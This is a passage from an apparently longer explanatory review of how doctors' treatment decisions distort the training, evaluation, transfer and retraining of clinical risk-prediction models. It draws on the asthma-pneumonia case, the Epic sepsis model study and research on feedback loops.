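The weighted test depends on the same assumptions as the corrections it checks, so the test data must record the reasons for treatment as well as the model's inputs. Keogh and van Geloven add that the tester should estimate new weights from the test data, because doctors there may have allocated treatment differently.

A model can therefore pass the weighted test when the test shares its error. If nobody recorded severity in the example above, the model would predict 14% instead of 20%, and a weighted test on new patients from the same hospital would also give 14%. The weighted test can still show that a model predicts the wrong kind of risk, as it does for the reversed model.

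The test data may also include few of the patients who matter most. If the invented hospital kept 30% of its first 10,000 patients for testing, only about 15 of those kept would be asthma patients who didn't get intensive care. If three of the 15 died, the 95% confidence interval for their death rate would run from roughly 7% to 45%, which doesn't quite rule out the reversed model's 7.4%.

Wrong weights bias the estimate of a model's performance, but often less than using no weights. In a second simulation by Boyer and colleagues, the true AUC without treatment was 0.784. The ordinary test gave 0.742, and a weighted test based on a wrong model of doctors' decisions gave 0.762. A doubly robust version gave 0.782 despite the wrong weights. Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated the assumptions in some of their simulations, and their method was still less biased than the unweighted shortcut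 in 58 of 64 comparisons.

Boyer and colleagues compared two models of cardiovascular disease, using data from 4,149 Americans who had never taken statins. One model did not account for statins that people started later, and the other predicted their risk without statins. The first model scored slightly better on the ordinary test, but the second scored better on all three tests of statin-free risk. However, those three tests gave the same model Brier scores of 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. The scores should roughly agree if the tests' assumptions hold, so at least one was probably wrong. The scores also differed from each other by more than any difference the tests found between the two models.

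Few model developers have tried any of these evaluations. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies on predicting risk under a specified treatment, and none of the studies had assessed how well the predictions performed.

### The Epic sepsis model

In the asthma case, doctors' actions masked a risk in the data. Their actions can also reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and antibiotics, so a model that uses those orders can appear to predict sepsis that doctors have already noticed.

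*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for one of the most widely used sepsis models in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a medical-records company, developed the model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's medical centre, a score of 6 or more triggers an alert.

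The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations there between October 2018 and December 2020, and sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). For each hospitalization, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before a cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
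| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then, or until doctors first acted if that was earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign that doctors had acted. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A score could therefore count as an early warning in the second row even though a doctor was already treating the patient.

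Kamran and colleagues conclude that the model did not help to identify sepsis before doctors recognized it. The figures support that for this hospital, but they don't show that the model got most of its accuracy by copying doctors. Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder because less information is available. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record when doctors first acted, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The performance of a simple comparison model that used information such as vital signs and past visits, but no orders, fell from 0.60 to 0.51, which is more than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47.

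Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours into their stay, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had many more chances to get a high score. But hospital alerts work the same way, so this weakness affects the alerts as well as the measurement.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. The model could help at some hospitals and not others, because an alert that gives a good team no new information might still prompt a slower team to act sooner. An AUC doesn't measure that effect.

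Even the time when a patient meets the sepsis criteria may be too late a cut-off. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models learn to predict. A model could therefore warn of sepsis several hours before the patient meets that definition and still be later than the clinicians.

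The AUCs of the pneumonia models have a similar problem, because some of the models' inputs were recorded after the decision to admit the patient.

### Models that harm patients and keep their AUC

Some developers plan to check a model's accuracy again once doctors are using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose paper on self-fulfilling prophecies appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2025, prove that this check can also mislead. They analyse the simple case described earlier, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now treat only the group that a model selects. They call a model harmful if one group does worse after its introduction, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. A model can be both. Some invented numbers for their radiotherapy example, with 1,000 patients in each group, show how:

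| | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: doctors treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After: doctors treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The change causes 200 extra deaths, but it also moves the two groups' survival rates further apart, which makes the patients easier to rank. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would see an improvement.

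In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC shows whether the model helped or harmed, provided the hospital knows how doctors used it:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
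| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The most worrying case is rationing, in which doctors start to reserve a treatment that helps both groups for patients who are likely to do well. The AUC then can't fall, however many of the other patients die. If doctors instead reserve a helpful treatment for patients at high risk, the AUC always falls, so under that policy the model can cause harm without lowering the AUC only if the treatment is bad for some patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments suggest that the effects need not be extreme, and that a harmful model's AUC can rise by more than 0.1.

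Intensive care units often ration treatment by prognosis. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, the heart-and-lung machine, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, and they die as predicted. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss a starker case, in which doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome. The patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

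The reversed asthma model's AUC would instead fall, from 0.51 to 0.48, if the invented hospital sent its 500 patients with asthma home and 100 of them died, because the group that the model ranked as safest would now have the higher death rate. The hospital could therefore find the mistake by checking the model's accuracy later, but only after 63 extra deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was well calibrated on past patients and remains so once doctors use it to decide on treatment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that improves care should therefore become miscalibrated. Harm can also cause miscalibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model would keep predicting 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive, which shows harm, whereas survival above 40% would have shown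 a benefit. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could produce the same gap.

These results don't apply to a model that only informs patients about their prognosis, since such a model can stay calibrated and still be useful. They also assume that doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced, which is rarely true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues themselves recommend the table only for working out whether an untested model has already done harm, not for evaluating new ones.

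### Randomising doctors or wards

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps patients is to randomise access to it. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals get the model, then compare the outcomes of all patients in the two groups. Randomising individual patients works less well, because doctors may apply what they learn from the model to patients in the control group. In their 1997 pneumonia paper, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomising doctors, and van Amsterdam and colleagues call a cluster-randomised trial the best way to demonstrate that a model is safe to use.

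Such a trial needs no causal diagram and no record of why doctors treated particular patients. But its result applies only to the model as those doctors used it. If they ignored the pneumonia model whenever a patient had asthma, the trial would find no harm, and a hospital whose doctors followed the model more closely could not rely on that finding. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations.

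A trial can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose half of the doctors follow the reversed model and send patients with asthma home. The risk of death among patients with asthma rises from 7.4% to 20%, but the risk among all patients rises only from 10.6% to 11.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that overall difference, the trial would need about 38,500 patients in each arm. If the researchers planned to compare patients with asthma separately, they would need only about 113 of them in each arm, or roughly 2,300 patients per arm in total. Either trial would need more patients in practice, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Anyone planning a trial should therefore name in advance every group whose risk factor has a suspicious sign.

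Trials of this kind are expensive and can take years. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that patients and medical practice may change so much in that time that the model needs retraining and retesting. Cheaper comparisons give weaker evidence. For example, Sheth and colleagues compared patients' hospital use across clinics instead of measuring a model's accuracy, but they did not randomise the clinics.

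A hospital without a comparison group might argue that its new model works because fewer patients died than the model predicted. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this kind of argument requires when a new treatment, rather than a new model, is being evaluated. Its example uses synthetic data on proton therapy for head and neck cancer. Six months after treatment, 25% of 93 patients had difficulty swallowing, compared with a predicted 47% if they had received standard photon therapy.

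The difference of 22 percentage points measures the benefit only if several conditions hold. For instance, the risk with photon therapy must not have changed since the model's training data were collected, and doctors must not have chosen patients for proton therapy for unrecorded reasons that affect swallowing. If doctors had become better at planning photon treatment since then, the model would overestimate the risk and exaggerate the benefit of protons. Meijerink and colleagues say these conditions are largely untestable but can be made more believable by checking the model's predictions in related groups. An obvious group is the 207 patients who still received photon therapy in the same years.

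### What the guidelines ask about treatment

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a guideline with a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report. The checklist includes the model's intended purpose in the care pathway. Researchers should also "give details of any treatments received, and how they were handled", in both training and evaluation, and include treatments when they describe their patients.

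Those requests are useful but leave gaps. The item on how treatments were handled applies only "if relevant", and researchers who overlook the problem are the most likely to decide that it isn't relevant. Another item covers differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, but not in treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the checklist doesn't require researchers to report how doctors' responses to the predictions might change the model's performance. TRIPOD+AI also covers only reporting, so researchers could follow every item in a paper on the reversed pneumonia model and still recommend the model.

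*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a model and its evaluation. It has 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation, in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. None of these domains is specifically about treatment. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, says the predictors domain covers whether inputs are available at the time of intended use. Under that domain, an assessor could raise the Epic model's use of antibiotic orders or the 48-hour values in the pneumonia data.

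PROBAST+AI defines risk of bias as systematic error in the estimates of a model's predictive performance. A test of the reversed asthma model could therefore have a low risk of bias, because it correctly estimates the model's AUC and calibration for patients treated as they were in the data. The objection fits better under applicability, which concerns whether the model suits the assessor's intended use. But an assessor would first have to notice that the intended use changes who gets treated.

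### Questions for a developer

The guidelines leave much of this to the reviewer, who should ask the developer directly:

1. **What decision will the model inform, and what treatment do its predictions assume?** "Usual care" is a poor answer if the decision is whether to withhold part of that care.
2. **If doctors follow the model, who will get less treatment than now?** The developer should be able to count these patients and describe them. For the pneumonia model, they would include people with asthma whose pneumonia looks mild.
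3. **How often did patients with each major risk factor receive the treatment in the data?** If nearly all of them did, the data can say little about their risk without it.
4. **Had doctors already acted when the model made its prediction?** The developer should report the AUC for predictions made before the first relevant test or treatment order.
5. **Which risk factors have an unexpected sign, and what did you do about them?** A developer who edited a term should say who chose the new value and why.
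6. **How does the model perform under the treatment that its predictions assume?** The answer should include calibration for the groups in question 2, with the real number of patients behind each weighted figure.
7. **Which reasons for treatment are missing from the data?** Doctors who worked at the hospital can answer this better than the developer can.
8. **Has anyone compared patients' outcomes with and without the model?** If so, ask whether chance decided who got it, how often doctors followed it, and which groups the researchers chose to examine before they saw the results.

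## Using the model where patients are treated differently

When a model predicts risk under observed care, its predictions depend on how the hospitals in its data treated their patients. The predictions can be wrong at a hospital that treats equally ill patients differently. Treatment can also change within one hospital, sometimes because doctors have started using the model.

### Two hospitals with the same patients

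Suppose a second hospital treats another 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 500 have asthma. They are as ill as the patients at the invented hospital, and intensive care works equally well. But the second hospital sends 15% of all its patients to intensive care, whether or not they have asthma. By the earlier formula, the death rate of its patients with asthma is:

(0.15 × 6%) + (0.85 × 20%) = 17.9%

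| | First hospital | Second hospital | Equal numbers from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma who get intensive care | 90% | 15% | 52.5% |
| Death rate with asthma | 7.4% | 17.9% | 12.65% |
| Death rate without asthma | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |

A model trained at the first hospital would predict 37 deaths among the second hospital's patients with asthma, but about 90 of them would die. Even an insurer or planner, who could rely on the 7.4% at the first hospital, could not rely on it at the second.

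Hospitals often respond to inaccurate predictions by recalibrating the model. The simplest method adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. At the second hospital, the model predicts an overall death rate of 10.6%, and the true rate is 11.2%. Adding a constant to close that gap would raise the prediction for patients with asthma only from 7.4% to 7.8%, and for everyone else from a correct 10.8% to 11.3%. A constant large enough to correct the asthma prediction would raise the prediction for the other patients to 25%.

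Training on both hospitals doesn't solve the problem either. With equal numbers from each, the model learns a risk of 12.65% for patients with asthma, which is too high for one hospital and too low for the other. Asthma now appears harmful, but only because of the mix of hospitals. If more than about 68% of the patients with asthma came from the first hospital, asthma would look protective again. Adding more hospitals would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be an average over their treatment policies.

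The biology is the same at both hospitals, and so are the four risks of death under a given treatment (6% and 20% with asthma, 4% and 12% without). A developer who had estimated these risks could give them to any similar hospital. That hospital could use them directly for decisions about intensive care, and combine them with its own treatment rates to forecast deaths.

Even these risks transfer only if "intensive care" means about the same thing in both hospitals and their patients with asthma are similarly ill. If one hospital records only severe asthma and the other records every childhood diagnosis, the 20% will not carry over. If doctors choose patients for intensive care by severity, the forecast needs separate risks for severe and mild cases.

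### Finding out why the predictions are wrong

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers who adjust a miscalibrated model without asking what went wrong. They collected cases in which someone had looked for the cause, and several involved treatment. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated the risk in a multinational study, whose researchers attributed this to different admission policies and sedation practices. A model of heart disease and diabetes, based on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated the risk in Australians followed from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs.

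These explanations are plausible, but researchers mostly proposed them after seeing the errors. The Australian study also defined cardiovascular disease differently, which could explain part of the gap.

The cause determines how long a correction will last. Suppose the second hospital plans to start sending 90% of its patients with asthma to intensive care next year. If it retrains the asthma term on this year's deaths, it will get 17.9%, which will be far too high under the new policy, when the original 7.4% would be right. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a similar case. A hospital is about to adopt another hospital's method of grading tumours, and would do better to keep the original model.

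### Models designed to transfer

In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) started from the asthma case. Caruana and colleagues had proposed repairing such a model by hand. Schulam and Saria thought the underlying problem was that models were trained to predict outcomes under whatever treatment policy produced the data.

They tested this on simulated hospital patients. Each patient had a health score that varied over 24 hours, and each treatment raised it for two hours. After 12 hours, the models had to predict how low the score would be at the end of the day without further treatment. An ordinary model learned how scores usually developed, including the effects of any later treatment. A counterfactual model of the same mathematical form estimated the effect of treatment separately, so it could predict the score without further treatment.

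Schulam and Saria trained both models on patients treated under policy A, then again under policies B and C, and tested every version on the same new patients. Policy C broke the counterfactual model's assumptions, one of which is that doctors' choices depend only on recorded information. The table shows the share of patient pairs that changed order, calculated from their measure of rank agreement.

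| Training policy | Model | Average change in risk score since A (scale 0 to 1) | Pairs of patients in a different order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | | | 0.853 |
| A | Counterfactual | | | 0.872 |
| B | Ordinary | 0.083 | 7% | 0.832 |
| B | Counterfactual | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.872 |
| C | Ordinary | 0.162 | 18% | 0.806 |
| C | Counterfactual | 0.128 | 22% | 0.829 |

Between policies A and B, the ordinary model's risk score for the same patient changed by an average of eight points out of 100, while the counterfactual model's score barely changed. The ordinary model's AUC fell by only 0.02, so a hospital that checked only the AUC might not have noticed the shift in scores.

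Under policy C, the counterfactual model lost most of its advantage. Its ranking of patients changed more than the ordinary model's, although its AUC was still higher. Like the corrections for a single hospital, the method therefore works only when the records contain the reasons for treatment.

Schulam and Saria also applied the counterfactual model to records of 428 intensive-care patients with signs of kidney failure, to predict how creatinine would have changed with more or less dialysis. The model fitted the observed measurements better than a version that ignored treatment, but they could not check its predictions for treatments that patients did not receive.

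Saria also worked with Adarsh Subbaswamy on a related approach, in which the model builder specifies in advance which parts of the data will differ between hospitals. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) proposes removing a model's "vulnerable" variables, those whose association with the outcome may change from place to place. Removing them can discard a lot of useful information.

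*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a model meant to detect lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease, but the records don't include smoking. Hospitals differ in how often their doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers.

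An ordinary model would learn that people who take aspirin are more likely to have cancer, since many of them smoke. That pattern would mislead at a hospital where doctors prescribe aspirin to different kinds of patients. Dropping aspirin isn't enough, because aspirin also affects chest pain. The only safe choice of variables is to use none, so the model predicts the same risk for every patient.

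Subbaswamy and colleagues' alternative, called graph surgery, keeps both variables but removes the doctors' prescribing habits from the calculation:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side depends on how common cancer is and how often people with and without cancer feel pain, given whether they take aspirin. It does not include the probability that a smoker gets aspirin, so a change in that probability does not affect the prediction. In the pneumonia example, we would remove the probability that a patient with asthma goes to intensive care, which leaves the 6% and the 20%.

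This stability can reduce accuracy. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' simulations, ordinary regression predicted better than graph surgery in settings close to the training data, and graph surgery did better only when the settings differed more.

Their test of graph surgery on real data used bicycle rentals, with seasons standing in for different hospitals. Graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight comparisons and the highest in two others. They had to guess the causal diagram, as a hospital often would. The experiment shows that the method can work on real data, but it is weak evidence about medicine.

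Later research has connected these ideas with methods for predicting risk under a stated treatment. Boyer and colleagues, for example, list a change in treatment patterns, over time or between places, as one of the main reasons for making counterfactual predictions. The newer work also provides a way to test such predictions on real records, which Schulam and Saria lacked for their dialysis patients, though the test needs the same assumptions.

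### When the model changes the treatment

A model that influences doctors changes the data used to train its successor. Suppose the first hospital retrains its model every year on the previous year's patients. Doctors send patients with asthma home if the model gives them a lower risk than other patients, and send 90% of them to intensive care if it gives them a higher risk. As before, assume the risk at home is 20%.

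| Year | Predicted risk with asthma | What doctors do | Deaths among 500 patients with asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | Intensive care for 90% | 37 |
| 2 | 7.4% | Send them home | 100 |
| 3 | 20% | Intensive care for 90% | 37 |
| 4 | 7.4% | Send them home | 100 |

Each year, the model is right about the previous year's patients but wrong about the current ones. Asthma alternately looks safe and dangerous, and there are 63 extra deaths every second year. Retraining monthly would only make its apparent risk change more often, since doctors would still send patients with asthma home half the time.

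Training on all the data since year 1 would slow the cycle without ending it. The hospital would send patients with asthma home in year 2, treat them in years 3 and 4, and send them home again in year 5, because three years of low death rates would have brought their average back below 10.8%. In the long run, it would send them home in about 27% of years.

Real doctors would respond less abruptly, so the predictions might settle down. Suppose doctors send another 3% of the patients with asthma to intensive care for each extra percentage point of predicted risk. That lowers the group's death rate by 0.42 points (3% of 14), so each swing in the predictions is less than half the size of the one before. The swings shrink over time if doctors send less than about another 7% of patients per point, and grow if they send more.

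This matches a general result in the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence what they predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that repeated retraining reaches a fixed point if the model's influence on the data is small. But a fixed point is only a prediction that matches the outcomes of the care it leads to. In the asthma example, it would be some mixture of the 6% and the 20%, so it would still understate the danger of sending patients home.

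Other loops reinforce the prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues describe an example in which a hospital denies ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts a 9% chance of survival. When the hospital retrains the model on the resulting deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital could not find out because none of them receive it.

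The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such loops self-fulfilling and the opposite kind self-negating. Which kind occurs depends largely on how doctors respond to a high predicted risk. Treating high-risk patients more, as in the asthma example, tends to make the prediction wrong, while giving up on them tends to make it come true.

A self-negating loop can occur because a model is helping patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Doctors might then stop trusting the model, or the hospital might retrain it to predict lower risk, and its predictions would no longer prompt the treatment that was working.

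These examples are hypothetical, and Balcarcel and colleagues present no new data. They think the least desirable option is to ignore treatment and hope that feedback stays small. They see more promise in randomised trials, models that predict risk under each treatment, and continual updating, but they warn that there is little guidance on updating and that frequent updates can introduce new biases.

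### What retraining does to accuracy

In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that when a prognostic model succeeds in guiding care, that success can make its later predictions less reliable. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, agreed about the problem but disagreed with the remedy of adding treatments to the model directly. They argued for using causal methods to predict a patient's risk without intervention, because otherwise updating a successful model makes high-risk patients look safer than they are.

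The best evidence on the size of the problem comes from a 2023 simulation study by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. Using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, they simulated what would happen if doctors acted on a model's predictions, varying how often doctors followed the model and how well their treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the outcome, and measured specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly left unflagged.

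| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a mortality model once after doctors have used it | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Build a mortality model after doctors have used a kidney-injury model | Specificity falls by 8% to 15% |
| Use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The first result has the same cause as the asthma finding. If a model flags a patient with alarming test results and treatment saves that patient, the records show alarming results followed by survival. A model retrained on those records underestimates the danger of such results. A good model can therefore create new reversed risk factors in the next model by preventing deaths.

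The second result means a hospital can have this problem with a brand-new model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that follow sepsis, which changes the data for any later model of mortality.

The ranges are wide because nobody knows in advance how closely doctors will follow a model or how much their response will help. Vaid and colleagues also simulated only models that give yes-or-no answers. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital. The simulation still gives good reason to doubt that routine retraining is harmless, and Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation.

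Retraining can still be useful. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* retrained a model on patients from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on patients from 2020. The c-index improved under every method of handling missing data, from a range of 0.69–0.84 to 0.79–0.85. New data can correct for changes in patients, tests and record-keeping. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doctors acting on the model's predictions, which Vaid and colleagues found to be damaging in simulations.

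*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes a system that learns from new patients in real time, to shorten the delay between noticing a problem and correcting it. This would help if a new virus or blood test had made the model out of date. In the asthma loop, it would only bring on the next reversal sooner, unless the system also accounted for treatment. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues likewise support continuous updating only when it is combined with causal methods.

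### Models trained on large collections of health records

Several research groups now train general-purpose models on the health records of whole populations. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, Delphi-2M, trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Delphi-2M uses the same kind of neural network as a chatbot, but it predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, rather than the next word in a text. Its predictions cover more than 1,000 diseases and death.

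Delphi-2M uses past diagnoses, age, sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use as inputs, but not treatment. It therefore predicts risk under the care that patients in its training data received, and it could learn reversed risk factors as the pneumonia models did. Shmatko and colleagues mention prescription records as a possible additional input.

Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model on 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on British data, even though the Danish records lacked information on smoking, alcohol and weight. This suggests that many of the patterns hold in another country. It is weaker evidence that the model works where patients are treated differently, because an average AUC across hundreds of diseases could hide a reversal in one of them, and the two countries may treat many conditions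 in similar ways.

Delphi-2M learned some patterns that come from how UK Biobank gathered its data. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times as high for participants who already had some other hospital record as for those who had none. Some of that difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be less healthy, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of it to missing records.

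They warn against reading the model's associations as causes that someone could act on. A model of risk under observed care suits one use they suggest, forecasting how much disease a region will have. Another, supporting medical decisions, would require more caution. Adding prescriptions to the inputs would not be enough, since blood-pressure tablets appeared to raise a woman's risk in the PREDICT example. A larger dataset doesn't help either, for the same reason that adding hospitals did not fix the 12.65%.

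### Adopting and monitoring a model

A hospital considering someone else's model can take these steps:

1. **Compare treatment rates.** Ask the developer how often patients with each major risk factor received the relevant treatment in the training data, and count the same thing locally. Ten patients with asthma would usually be enough to tell a hospital that sends 15% of them to intensive care from one that sends 90%. If the developer can't supply the rates, the hospital can't tell what care the predictions assume.
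2. **Run the model silently.** Calculate predictions for local patients without showing them to doctors, then compare them with what happened. This has to come first, because a clean test is no longer possible once doctors respond to the predictions.
3. **Check calibration by group.** At the second hospital, about 65 patients with asthma (from roughly 1,300 with pneumonia) would give an 80% chance of detecting that the 7.4% was wrong. Detecting the error from the death rate of all patients together would take about 27,000.
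4. **Find the cause of any error before correcting it.** If treatment differs, use a model that predicts risk under each treatment, or leave the affected patients out.
5. **Record how doctors use the model.** For each patient, log the prediction, whether a doctor saw it, what treatment followed and when, and why the doctor overruled the model if that happened. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record model use if predictive models are to remain viable.
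6. **Watch treatment rates as well as deaths.** Suppose the share of patients with asthma who get intensive care falls from 90% to 60% after the first hospital adopts a model. Fewer than 20 patients would usually be enough to notice the fall. The rise in their death rate, from 7.4% to 11.6%, would take about 350 patients to detect.
7. **Retrain only with treatment taken into account.** Use the methods for estimating risk under a stated treatment, and include the old model's prediction among the reasons for treatment.

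The last step would stop the asthma loop. A hospital that had logged treatment could estimate a 6% risk with intensive care and 20% without it, and those figures would not change when doctors changed their behaviour. But the hospital would have to keep the data from year 1, because no patient with asthma went to intensive care in year 2. It could not estimate how well intensive care works for these patients from the year 2 records alone. This problem happens more often when doctors follow a model more strictly, because patients with the same score all get the same treatment.

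Researchers disagree about how much local testing is reasonable. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, calls testing in new patients and settings the minimum for credibility and warns that a model that works at one hospital may not work at the next. Its example is the Epic sepsis model, which at one large academic centre missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations.

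Swaminathan and colleagues reply that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and that 5,000 separate studies would cost too much. They would rather learn why models fail and apply that knowledge everywhere. A small hospital can use that knowledge and also do some local checking for treatment differences. It may never have enough deaths to check a model's calibration, but it can count how many of its patients with asthma go to intensive care.

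Monitoring can also show whether the model affects patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether predictions are changing outcomes. A hospital could repeat this test as its practice changes. A simpler option is to introduce the model on some wards before others, in random order, and compare treatment and deaths between them. If neither differs, feedback is unlikely to be a serious problem and ordinary retraining is safer, but the model may not be helping patients much.
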